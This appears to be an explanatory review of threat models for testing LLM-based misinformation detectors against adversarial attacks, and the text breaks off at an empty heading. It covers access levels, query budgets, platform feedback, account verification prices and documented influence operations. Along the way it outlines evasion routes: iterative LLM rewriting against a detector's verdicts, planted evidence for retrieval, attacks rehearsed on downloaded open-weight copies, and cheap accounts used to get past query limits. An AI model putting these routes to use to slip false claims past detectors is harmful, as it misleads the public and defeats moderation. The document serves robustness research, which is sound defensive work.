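# Threat models for attacks on LLM-based misinformation detectors: judging robustness when access, queries and feedback are limited

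## LLM-based misinformation detectors and the parts of a threat model

A misinformation detector is any system that labels a text as misinformation or judges a claim true or false. Misinformation means false or misleading information, whatever the intent. Platforms run detectors because people publish false claims faster than anyone can check them. Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues (2025) note in *CAMOUFLAGE* that checking one claim can take a professional fact-checker hours or days. Some platforms use detectors as a first filter ahead of human moderators, and others let them act alone. Many recent detectors rely on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text and can then classify, summarise or write it.

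People who spread false claims have a reason to evade the detector, and they can experiment with ways to do it. High accuracy on a fixed test set therefore doesn't show how well the detector performs against someone trying to fool it. Its robustness, meaning its ability to keep returning correct verdicts on deliberately altered texts, depends on the attacker. An engineer with a copy of the model can do things that a stranger with ten attempts and a yes-or-no answer to each cannot. Security researchers state their assumptions about the attacker in a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, feedback and budget, and what counts as success. They call the system under attack the target.

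### Kinds of detector

The simplest design is the fine-tuned text classifier. Engineers take a pretrained language model, such as BERT or the larger GEMMA, and train it further on labelled examples until it assigns each text one of two labels. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) presents BODEGA, a benchmark built around such classifiers. Its four tasks are to spot strongly partisan news articles, propaganda in single sentences, rumours in Twitter threads, and claims that a supplied piece of evidence refutes. Later attack research, including *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), uses the same tasks. In the news task, the classifier receives a whole article but cannot check its facts. It learns the writing style of outlets that journalists have rated as partisan, so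 a successful attack there defeats a style detector, whether or not the article contains a falsehood.

A developer can also skip the extra training and ask a general-purpose LLM whether a claim is true, perhaps with a few worked examples or an instruction to reason in steps. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that such a system relies only on what the model learned in training, so it lacks information about recent events.

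Evidence-based pipelines fill that gap by retrieving documents and comparing them with the claim. Older ones search a fixed collection, often Wikipedia, and pass the results to a small classifier. The search-enabled systems that Ou and colleagues study use an LLM to interpret the claim, write search queries for the open web, summarise the results and reach a verdict. An agentic system also lets the LLM direct the work by splitting the claim into sub-questions, choosing tools, searching several times and combining the answers. In *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey of LLMs as attackers, defenders and weak points, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn that an error in one step of such a system can spread to later steps.

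Another kind of detector is the search chatbot, a general assistant with web access that ordinary users ask whether a claim is true. It works similarly to the search-enabled pipeline but usually answers in free prose, so a tester has to decide how to turn a hedged paragraph into a verdict before counting results. The tester also has to allow for answers that differ between runs.

Some detectors hardly use the text and look instead at how a post spreads or at the record of the account behind it. An attacker would then work on accounts and sharing patterns rather than wording. Research on attacks is also divided between fact-checking pipelines and classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025), the broadest survey of attacks on fact-checking pipelines, deliberately leaves out fake-news classifiers, while BODEGA's fact-checking task supplies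 the evidence and so doesn't test retrieval. A robustness figure from one of these two areas is weak evidence of how robust a detector from the other is.

### One claim through an evidence-based pipeline

Suppose someone posts that Marlow Bay, an invented town, closed its only hospital in March. In this example, the hospital actually shut one ward for two weeks. Liu and colleagues divide fact-checking into four stages, and the post passes through them as follows.

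| Stage | What happens to the hospital claim | What an outsider can see | What an outsider can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim detection | The system selects the sentence as specific and consequential enough to check | Usually nothing | The wording of the post |
| Evidence retrieval | The system turns the claim into search terms and fetches a hospital notice and a local news report | The sources, if the system cites them | The search terms, indirectly, through the wording; the pool of documents, if the system searches places where the outsider can publish |
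| Verdict prediction | The system compares claim and documents, computes a probability of 0.93 that the claim is false, and returns "refuted" | The verdict; the probability only if the interface returns it | Nothing directly |
| Justification | The system writes two sentences that cite the notice | The explanation, if the operator shows it | Nothing directly |

An outsider can influence a detector through the wording of a claim or through the documents used as evidence. Of the 53 attacks that Liu and colleagues catalogue, 38 alter or generate claims and 13 alter or generate evidence. The other two build new claim-evidence pairs to expose bias in a benchmark, which is useful for research but not something a person trying to get a post past a detector would do. Planted evidence consists of false documents placed where a detector may retrieve them. Researchers disagree about how realistic this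 threat is. Ou and colleagues consider control over evidence hard to obtain when a system searches the open web, whereas Liu and colleagues treat poisoned evidence as a threat on a par with altered claims.

The hospital claim also shows why two verdicts may be too few. FEVER, the benchmark that most of the surveyed studies use, checks claims against Wikipedia and labels them "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". If the pipeline fails to find the hospital's notice, it may return "not enough info". The system hasn't endorsed the claim, but the post avoids the "refuted" label, which may be enough for someone who only wants it to keep circulating. BODEGA drops the third label to keep its tasks binary, so its results don't cover this outcome.

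### Adversarial examples

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a broad definition, in which an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Much of the literature uses a narrower definition, which covers only slightly altered versions of inputs that the model handles correctly. The narrower definition comes from image recognition, where changes to pixel values can be too small for anyone to see.

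Changes to text can't be hidden in this way, as Przybyła and colleagues point out, and altering one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. If the poster rewrites the hospital claim to report the temporary closure of a ward, the detector will correctly accept it, so the attack has not succeeded. Experiments on text therefore need a validity check, a test that the altered text still makes the original claim and reads naturally.

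Gilmer and colleagues ask who chooses the starting point, a question that misinformation research tends to skip. In most experiments the researcher gives the attacker an item from a dataset, and the attacker must preserve its content. A real author may not have that constraint. Someone intent on claiming that a particular hospital is closing does have it, but someone who only wants the town to distrust its health service can drop that claim and write a different one. An attack success rate measured on fixed items probably understates how vulnerable the detector is to the second kind of author.

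### The parts of a threat model

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, say that a threat model should specify the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Their reason is that without stated limits, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could rewrite the model. For a misinformation detector, it is useful to divide capabilities more finely, because access, feedback and budget vary independently.

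The attacker's goal is either to pass a false claim or to discredit a true one, for instance by getting the hospital's own correction labelled false. Przybyła and colleagues distinguish an untargeted attack, in which any change of verdict counts, from a targeted attack, in which non-credible content that the classifier had caught must now pass as credible. Bethany and colleagues formally define the goal as a verdict that differs from the truth, which includes errors in both directions. Results for the two directions should be reported separately. If an operator requires more certainty before labelling anything false, true claims become harder to discredit and false ones easier to pass, and a pooled average hides this trade-off.

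Knowledge is the information the attacker has before starting: the type of model, the training data, the instructions given to an LLM and the defences in place. Access is what the attacker can inspect or interact with. Feedback is what the target returns after each attempt. The budget is the limit on what the attack may use, and a report should always name its unit, whether queries, money, accounts, time or planted documents. A query is one text submitted to the target. Practice on a substitute detector, which the attacker can query freely, does not count towards the query budget and needs to be reported separately. Ou and colleagues, for example, let their attacker practise on a substitute without limit before attacking the real target.

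These parts fit into a short formal statement. Let f be the detector, x the original text and y its true label, with 1 for misinformation and 0 for anything else. The attacker looks for an altered text x' such that

f(x') ≠ y, V(x, x') = 1, and q ≤ T.

V is the validity check, which returns 1 when x' passes. The attacker submits q texts to f, including the final one, and T is the query limit. An attack passes a false claim when y = 1 and f(x') = 0, and discredits a true one when y = 0 and f(x') = 1.

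After submitting each text, the attacker receives a reply r and uses it, along with earlier replies and prior knowledge, to choose the next text. Most classifiers compute a score s(x) and return f(x) = 1 when the score exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5. If r is the score, the attacker can keep changes that lower it. If r is only f(x), the attacker learns which side of the threshold a text fell on, but not how far from it. Przybyła and colleagues give an example in which an attack program tried 26 variants of one sentence. The classifier went from 94.76% certain of the correct label to 54.65% certain of the wrong one. An attacker with scores can see that shift as it happens, while an attacker without them would see only the label change at the end.

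Papers differ in what the label 1 means, so it should be checked before comparing them. Przybyła and colleagues and Ou and colleagues use 1 for false or non-credible text, while Bethany and colleagues use it for a true claim.

The success condition is already met if the detector misclassifies the original text. Some studies require the detector to classify that text correctly before the attack, and others, as Carlini and colleagues note, do not. For example, a detector might catch 80 of 100 false claims before any attack, and an attack might then get 20 of those 80 past it. The attack success rate, the share of attacked items on which the attack achieves its goal, is 20 out of 80, or 25%. A paper that also counts the 20 claims the detector originally missed can report 40 out of 100, or 40%, for the same experiment.

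### From white-box access to no feedback

Attackers' access ranges from a great deal of information about the detector to none. With white-box access, the attacker can inspect the detector's parameters and compute with them, and so can calculate which parts of a text most affect the verdict. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe any output, and the amount of feedback varies. Under score feedback, the detector returns a number. If a new draft of the hospital claim lowers the probability of "false" from 0.93 to 0.81, it still fails, but the attacker knows the change helped. Under verdict-only feedback, the detector labels both drafts "refuted", so the attacker cannot tell that the second came closer to passing. With no feedback, the attacker submits once and has to rely on guesswork or on practice elsewhere.

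The order ranks settings by how much information the attacker gets, and measured results may not follow it. In *SoK*, a review of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) adapted a leading attack to a setting where the target returns the confidence of its top label. An existing attack that used only the label mostly beat the adapted one. More information cannot hurt an ideal attacker, who can ignore it. Published attacks are not ideal, so a weak result under generous access may only mean that nobody has yet built a good attack for that setting.

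The names for these levels are inconsistent across sources. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box attackers as having full knowledge of the system, black-box attackers as having minimal or no knowledge, and grey-box attackers as anything in between. Przybyła and colleagues call their setting grey-box because the attacker receives scores, a description of the model and the training data. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) calls every attack that queries the target grey-box and keeps "black-box" for attackers with no contact with the target at all. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) calls attackers with no contact "blind" and uses "black-box" for attackers who see labels.

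Two papers can both call an attack "black-box" and still differ in the feedback and number of queries they allow the attacker. Suya and colleagues allowed 100,000 queries per attack in their confidence-score experiment, while Bethany and colleagues report needing ten, with a true-or-false answer to each. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. They noted that the usual black-box attacker could observe the model's full output on any number of inputs, and they proposed separate settings for limited queries, partial information and labels only.

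In a pipeline, an attacker may also have different access to different components. Liu and colleagues describe evidence attacks that their designers tested with both white-box and black-box access to the retriever, the component that finds documents. A detector that combines a public search engine with a private LLM has no single access level, so a careful report gives one for each component.

Fact-checking research has been slow to record any of this. Liu and colleagues organised their survey by the component under attack and the size of the edit, partly because the underlying studies report model access too inconsistently to sort by it. They also found no standard set of models, metrics or limits on how far an attack may alter a text. Wei and colleagues list budgeted evaluation among the field's open problems. Success rates from different threat models therefore cannot be compared directly,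 a conclusion that *Physical AI* (2026) also draws in its survey of a quite different class of systems.

### Why testing began with the strongest attacker

Most early studies of adversarial examples, nearly all of them on images, assumed white-box access. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) says the main reason is that white-box access permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measure of a defence. Researchers also began to publish their models and defences, so anyone could repeat the test, which is much harder with a commercial service that changes without notice. Carlini and colleagues add an old principle from cryptography, that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

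They also argue for worst-case testing outside security. A system that fails on one in a billion inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of failing in a million random trials, but an adversary searching for the failure may find it.

BODEGA does not limit the number of queries an attack can make, because limits differ so much between services that a single limit would suit few of them. Instead, it reports the average number of queries used. This is a sensible choice for a shared benchmark, but readers cannot tell from the average what share of attacks would have finished within ten queries.

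In fact-checking, according to Liu and colleagues, most attacks on claims already assume black-box access, and white-box attacks on the component that reaches the verdict remain underexplored. White-box attacks are difficult partly because they usually follow the gradient, a calculation of how the output responds to small changes in the input. Following the gradient can lead to inputs that match no real word, and the gradient cannot be calculated through a web search.

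The worst case is worth knowing because an attacker with full access can ignore the parameters and behave like an outsider. The best possible white-box attack therefore succeeds at least as often as the best possible attack limited to ten verdicts, as long as the goal, the permitted changes and the validity check are the same. A detector that withstands the best possible white-box attack doesn't need to be tested against the more limited one. The bound also applies if the model leaks, and it already applies to a detector built on an open model that anyone can download.

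An experiment, however, runs a particular attack, not necessarily the strongest possible one. Carlini and colleagues describe defences that make standard white-box attacks fail by disrupting the gradient, although an attacker who knows about the disruption can recover the gradient's direction through ordinary queries. They therefore put little weight on any test without an adaptive attack, which the tester redesigns for the particular defence. Surviving only off-the-shelf white-box attacks does not establish the bound for a detector.

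Failure in the worst case also reveals little about weaker attackers. A detector that fails against an attacker with its parameters, or with thousands of scored queries, may still hold against one who sees only ten verdicts, but finding out requires a test with that limit. Gilmer and colleagues complained that papers on defences mostly studied toy games with no link to a specific security concern, and asked for at least one realistic scenario behind every set of rules. Carlini and colleagues accept that a test of one spam filter against people who cannot see the model should look very different from a worst-case study.

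## Establish what misinformation actors can do and what platforms show them

A realistic threat model for a misinformation detector can start from people who have already run deceptive campaigns. Since early 2024, AI developers have published reports on customers they banned for running influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion or political outcomes. The reports include a lot about operators' staff and tools, partly because operators ask chatbots to edit their internal documents, but much less about how operators deal with detectors. Testers therefore have to assume part of the threat model, and they should state which part they assumed.

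### What documented operations did

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an operator that sold influence as a service, using Claude, Anthropic's LLM, to run more than a hundred social media accounts that promoted its clients' political narratives. The Hacker News (2025) adds that these accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts on Facebook and X, and that the operator cared more about keeping its accounts running than about going viral. Such an operator has good reason not to risk established accounts by using them to test a detector. The cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) include comment spamming, apparently from the Philippines.

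State-backed work can be far larger. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on covert operations against dissidents and foreign politicians. One report claimed 300 operators in a single province, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. The user described thousands of accounts on more than 300 foreign platforms. The teams had supposedly tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

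Posting at scale did not bring much attention. By the user's own count, one unit made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) drew over 300 shares or comments. When the same user asked for help with a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, ChatGPT refused. The campaign apparently went ahead without it, and the user later recorded that platforms had taken down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

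OpenAI also describes a content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One prompt produced seven tweets, six of which appeared on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet passed 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed got 57 views on an account with 827 followers, so OpenAI thinks audience size mattered more than the text. An operator in that position may gain more from buying a bigger account than from improving the wording of a post.

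Other operations seek credibility through institutions instead of using crowds of fake accounts. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described Russian accounts that promoted a self-styled "expert community" based in Israel. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered two more cases. A Russian operation ran a research centre in Latin America, and CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that its local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. An Iranian operation pitched articles to real news outlets under seven invented bylines. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026.

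These false fronts matter to a tester because the article must first get past an editor, not a classifier. It then reaches social media as a link to a genuine news site, and a search-enabled detector may even retrieve it as evidence. OpenAI rated the Russian operation five out of six for impact, the highest rating it has given any operation it has disrupted. Fakti.bg's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* reports that the Russian group used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports, and that OpenAI saw both cases as an older kind of influence operation that used AI for some of the work.

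### Signs of probing, and where the reports are silent

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the closest case to systematic probing. The operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. A work report they uploaded showed that they had studied Facebook's groups, advertising tools, recommendation systems and reporting mechanisms. They described repeated testing of topics, formats and audiences, kept backup accounts, and separated their accounts' activity to hide the coordination from Facebook. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins across several platforms.

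This team has the patience and some of the software to run experiments on a detector, but OpenAI does not describe it submitting versions of a claim to learn which one a misinformation detector would pass. The team's stated concerns were reach and account survival. OpenAI found little or no engagement with most of the posts and put the activity in its lowest impact category.

Operators try to hide that a machine wrote their text. In a Russian campaign aimed at Africa, a user asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and to avoid a punctuation mark that readers associate with AI. OpenAI found one published article in which someone had simply deleted the mark, leaving garbled sentences. This crude evasion is meant to avoid suspicion about who wrote the text, not to change a verdict on whether it is true.

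The Chinese police material describes a different way of attacking moderation. The user claimed that operators had provoked a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of reports against his replies to trigger automated enforcement. The user also claimed that operators had forged documents from a US county court and sent them to a platform in the hope of a takedown. X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, but OpenAI could not confirm whether or how anyone had sent the reports. If the claims are accurate, the attackers used the complaints channel to suppress legitimate speech. A robustness test that only alters the wording of posts would miss this kind of attack.

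The lack of reported probing is weak evidence that nobody does it. The reports cover only operations that somebody caught, and a team that probes carefully is presumably harder to catch. AI developers see what customers type into their own models, but platforms hold the records of repeated posts and near-identical drafts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work, and the Takaichi campaign shows how much can happen outside a single developer's view.

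The remaining limit is that some of the evidence comes from the operators' own reports, which they may have exaggerated to impress their superiors. CNA reports that the Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could claim credit for, even if they had played no part in them. The figure of 300 operators and the list of more than 100 tactics in the Chinese material may be inflated for the same reason, although OpenAI did match some of the user's claims, including rare hashtags, to activity online.

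### What accounts cost

An attacker needs accounts to post on a platform, and needs more if the platform bans some of them. Most platforms ask a new user to confirm a code sent by text message. Vendors with racks of SIM cards sell these SMS verifications to people who want accounts in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), the first systematic study of this trade, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which records daily verification prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

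The averages below cover the year to July 2025 and come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

| Country of the phone number | Average price per verification | Platform | Global average per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
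| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta | $0.08 |

A verification doesn't always produce a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. Much of the gap came from the type of SIM, since platforms now block many virtual numbers. If a vendor charges for failed attempts, a ten-cent verification that works 21% of the time still costs only about 48 cents per working account.

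A Facebook account registered in one country can post about another's elections, and few readers will notice. On Telegram and WhatsApp, the phone number reveals the country, so operators need local numbers. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that demand from influence operations drove the increases, though the price data can't identify the buyers. They add that state actors often use their own closed infrastructure, which the price index would not capture.

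At the average price for X, verifying 200 accounts for the Takaichi campaign would cost about $20. This is only an indication of scale, because OpenAI does not say how the campaign got its accounts. The figure also excludes the work of making accounts look established, and a new account with no followers reaches almost nobody. Accounts that a platform already trusts cost more. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* lists one shop that advertises Google Ads accounts with elevated trust for £5 to £300, and another that sells TikTok accounts that have passed China's real-name check. These are advertised prices, and DomainTools, a security company, did not test whether the accounts worked.

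Because verifications are cheap, an attacker can get around a per-account limit on attempts by using more accounts. If a platform bans an account after five suspicious posts, the attacker can buy a new account for little money and make five more. Anyone who relies on bans to keep the query budget small should therefore show that the platform also links replacement accounts to the banned one.

### The evidence that real attackers use simple methods

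The best-known argument for testing against modest attackers comes from Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The team included researchers from universities, Meta and two security companies. They contend that real attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security practitioners have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. At a 2022 research seminar, "real attackers guess" was a recurring remark among industry participants.

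Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company's working detector of phishing websites, pages that imitate a legitimate site to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The researchers found that the vast majority looked unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, they saw tricks that phishers have used for decades and no sign that attackers had computed gradients.

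Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attacker's time often matters more than the number of queries, drawing on a 2021 anti-phishing contest. Contestants had to evade a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Ranking the teams by queries leaves out this difference in time. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an optimisation algorithm.

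Researchers had mostly ignored such costs. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, the team classed 88 as work on adversarial machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

It is unclear how far this carries over to misinformation. The phishing evidence has a gap because the sample included only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A highly effective attack would have produced a confident "legitimate" verdict, so the experts would never have seen it. The incident database has a similar weakness, since it contains only what people noticed and reported. The researchers acknowledge this in their conference slides, where they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer that they "cannot prove it (yet)". They also call for forensic work on adversarial examples. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based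 Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026), a paper on network intrusion, still cited them for the absence of concrete evidence but reported no new search for it.

The work also predates easy, fluent rewriting by LLMs. In 2021 a contestant needed expertise to produce many plausible variants of a phishing page, whereas someone can now get many variants of a false claim from a chatbot. Wei and colleagues list a growing body of research that uses LLMs to rewrite claims in response to a detector's output. This research doesn't show what operators actually do, but it weakens any inference that attackers are unsophisticated because they don't use gradients, since guessing with a good rewriting tool and checking each guess is already a black-box attack.

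The phishing data, the contest and the threat reports support a narrower conclusion about access. None of them shows an outsider who had a detector's parameters or scores. A test that gives the attacker thousands of scored queries still measures something useful, for the reasons Carlini and colleagues gave, but it does not model a documented actor.

### What a poster learns from a platform

A researcher's detector returns a verdict for each text, while a platform may respond with a notice, a label, a drop in views or nothing at all. Suppose again that someone posts the false claim that Marlow Bay closed its only hospital.

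| What the platform does | What the poster learns | What the poster still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the post and explains why | The post failed, and which rule the platform applied | How close it came to passing |
| Attaches a label or a fact-check | The post failed, as every reader can see | Whether a different wording would have escaped the label |
| Reduces its reach and sends a notice | The post failed | How far the reach fell |
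| Reduces its reach and sends nothing | Only that few people saw it | Whether the platform acted or readers weren't interested |
| Removes it two days later | For two days, that the post seemed to pass | Whether software, a moderator or a complaint led to the removal |
| Does nothing | The post is still up | Whether a detector passed it or never examined it |

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, requires hosting services to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict a post or an account because of illegal content or a breach of the service's terms. Restrictions include removing a post and demoting it, which means reducing its visibility. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground, and the available means of redress. Where applicable, the service must also say whether it used automated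 means to find the content or make the decision.

For an attacker, this is verdict-only feedback plus a reason, because Article 17 does not require a service to disclose a probability or a threshold. If the service ranks the hospital post low because people scroll past it, rather than because it broke a rule, the service does not have to explain the ranking. It also does not have to explain a decision to users whose electronic contact details it lacks, or to someone who spreads deceptive commercial content in high volume. A commercial spammer may therefore learn less than a political operator who posts from a fake account with a working email address.

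Article 20 also requires online platforms, apart from most small firms, to offer a free electronic complaints system for at least six months after a decision, and bars them from deciding complaints by automated means alone. An appeal therefore gives the poster a second verdict on the same text, this time with a person involved. Appeals are a poor source of repeated feedback because they are slow and Article 23 requires platforms to suspend the handling of complaints from people who often file manifestly unfounded ones. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, which is relevant to operators like those in the Chinese police material, who wanted other people's accounts restricted.

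Platforms now use LLMs in this process in ways that make "the detector" hard to isolate. Joel Kaplan of Meta wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (January 2025) that the company was replacing third-party fact-checking in the United States with notes written by users, and that it had begun using LLMs to provide a second opinion on some content before enforcement. In July 2025, X began a trial that let AI systems draft such notes, which appear only if human raters with differing views find them helpful. On such a platform, an LLM may provide a second opinion or draft a note, but people determine what readers see, and the poster gets no direct response from the model.

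Even where software makes the decision, the poster rarely sees the output of a single model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as four layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The early layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The final outcome reflects several layers and is not immediate. The researchers call such systems "invisible" because an attacker may get no usable feedback and may not know whether machine learning was involved. Their description concerns spam and is several years old, so it illustrates the kind of obstacle attackers face but does not establish how Facebook handles false claims today.

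A small calculation shows what this does to an attacker's knowledge. Say the poster gives a new draft of the hospital claim an even chance of passing the detector. Within a day, the platform removes 60% of the posts that the detector flags and 10% of those it passes, the latter for reasons such as suspicious account behaviour. If the draft is still up after a day, the probability that it passed is

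0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.69.

One surviving post has raised the poster's confidence from 50% to 69%. Three surviving copies on separate accounts would raise it to about 92% if the outcomes were independent, but platforms look for identical posts on several accounts when they search for coordinated activity. The percentages are invented, but on any platform that acts late, incompletely or on more than the text, a poster needs several attempts to learn what an unambiguous verdict would reveal in one.

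Public fact-checking services differ from platforms' moderation systems because they exist to answer queries. A customer submits a claim through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another) and normally receives an answer within seconds, sometimes with a score and an explanation. The operator can't withhold answers as a defence, but it can charge for requests, cap them, or block customers who submit dozens of versions of one claim. A search chatbot is closer to this kind of service than to a moderation system.

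Batool, Canino and colleagues, in *A Black-box Adversarial Attack on Fake News Detection Systems*, blur the difference somewhat. They argue that someone who keeps posting to learn how a platform classifies each text will look like a spammer and "almost certainly" lose the account, and that a fact-checking tool such as Google's might treat the requests as an attempt to overload it. Both claims are plausible, but the team assumed them and did not test them, since its experiments use models it trained itself. Platforms did remove accounts quickly in the Takaichi campaign, but that case doesn't show that repeated testing was the reason. A poster who loses an account in such a sweep also cannot easily tell whether the text or the account's behaviour caused the removal.

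A paper that reports a robustness result should therefore state which interface its test models. A test that gives the attacker ten immediate, reliable verdicts is a fair model of a public API with a strict query cap, but it overstates the feedback an attacker would get by posting on a platform, unless the attacker has enough accounts and patience to repeat each test.

### Reasons to test against stronger attackers

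Most documented actors are outsiders with many accounts and little information. Testing only against actors with this level of access is risky, because outsiders can gain much better access in several ways.

The easiest way for an attacker to get access to a detector is to download it. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify text according to a policy the operator writes. A platform can run such a model privately, but anyone else can also download the parameters, compute gradients and test unlimited texts without leaving a trace on the platform. The operator's policy, thresholds and other layers of moderation remain private, although an attacker can approximate the policy from the platform's published rules. If the operator has trained the model further on its own data, the attacker has only the original version, and attacks developed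 on it may or may not work on the operator's.

The Chinese police material is relevant to whether influence operators could do this. OpenAI says the user's reports described using open-weight models locally for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, but it couldn't confirm those claims. If they are true, the teams already have the hardware and staff to run an open-weight detector and query it privately without limit. Computing gradients takes more specialised skill, and there is no evidence that they have tried.

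Attackers could also learn about a detector from insiders. According to OpenAI, the US Department of Justice alleged in 2023 that Chinese officers had recruited a security engineer from at least one Western communications company. The case concerned the harassment of critics and didn't involve a misinformation detector, but an employee in a similar post could disclose a detector's thresholds or rules, which would take more effort to infer by posting from outside.

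Actors can also buy a kind of access. The Rybar user asked ChatGPT to edit proposals for interference campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious with an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. A tenth of that would cover 600,000 verifications at the average price for X. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the sales pitches, so the budget may never have existed. Still, an actor who can consider spending that much won't stop at ten queries to save a few cents on the next one.

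Apruzzese and colleagues don't deny any of this, but they say that a defence which works only against attackers with limited knowledge still has value, because such attackers are more common, and that people should weigh an attack by its cost. How common an attacker is makes a sound basis for deciding which tests to run first. It is a weaker basis for claiming that a detector is safe, because a single capable team that finds a reliable way past a widely used detector can sell the method to others. The weight to give that possibility depends on how the detector is built. If it uses published parameters unchanged, white-box access is the realistic assumption, whatever threat reports show about typical attackers. If it is a private model behind several layers of moderation, an attacker who sees only verdicts but has many cheap accounts fits the evidence better, and a white-box test shows how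 much easier the detector would be to evade if its parameters leaked.

### Actor profiles

The profiles below combine the documented cases with assumptions a tester has to add. Entries marked "claimed" are documented but rest on the operators' own reports, which OpenAI could only partly confirm.

| | Influence-for-hire firm | State unit with many operators | False-front publisher | Holder of a copied detector |
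|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Documented: spread clients' narratives and keep accounts alive | Documented (claimed): spread false stories and get critics' accounts restricted | Documented: reach the public through real outlets or a front organisation | Assumed: find texts that the live detector will pass |
| People and accounts | Documented: over 100 personas in Anthropic's case | Documented (claimed): 300 operators in one province, thousands of accounts | Documented: seven invented bylines in the Iranian case, unwitting local staff in the Russian one | Assumed: one skilled engineer, perhaps with an insider's help |
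| Use of LLMs | Documented: runs personas, writes comments and automation code | Documented (claimed): runs open-weight models locally | Documented: edits articles, pitches and internal reports | Assumed: produces candidate texts in bulk |
| Access to the detector | Assumed: black-box, through posts | Assumed: black-box, through posts and complaints | Assumed: little, since editors see the text first | Assumed: white-box for the model, none for private thresholds |
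| Feedback | Assumed: notices, bans and view counts | Documented (claimed): account removals. Assumed: notices and view counts | Assumed: editors' replies | Assumed: scores from the copy, verdicts at most from the live system |
| Systematic testing | Documented: one contractor described testing topics, formats and audiences. Assumed: any testing of a detector | Assumed: any testing of a detector | Assumed: none | Assumed: unlimited on the copy |

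## Set the query limit and price each attempt

None of the threat reports gives the number of attempts an operator makes per claim, so a tester has to choose a limit, and the choice can reverse the result. BERT-ATTACK, for example, is a program that replaces words in a text until a classifier changes its verdict. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) reports that it changed a BERT classifier's verdict on 96% of news articles with no query limit. With a limit of 50 queries per article, it changed none, according to *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*. A different attack changed 30% of the classifier's verdicts under the same limit, so BERT-ATTACK's failure does not show that the classifier is robust.

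### Benchmarks without a limit

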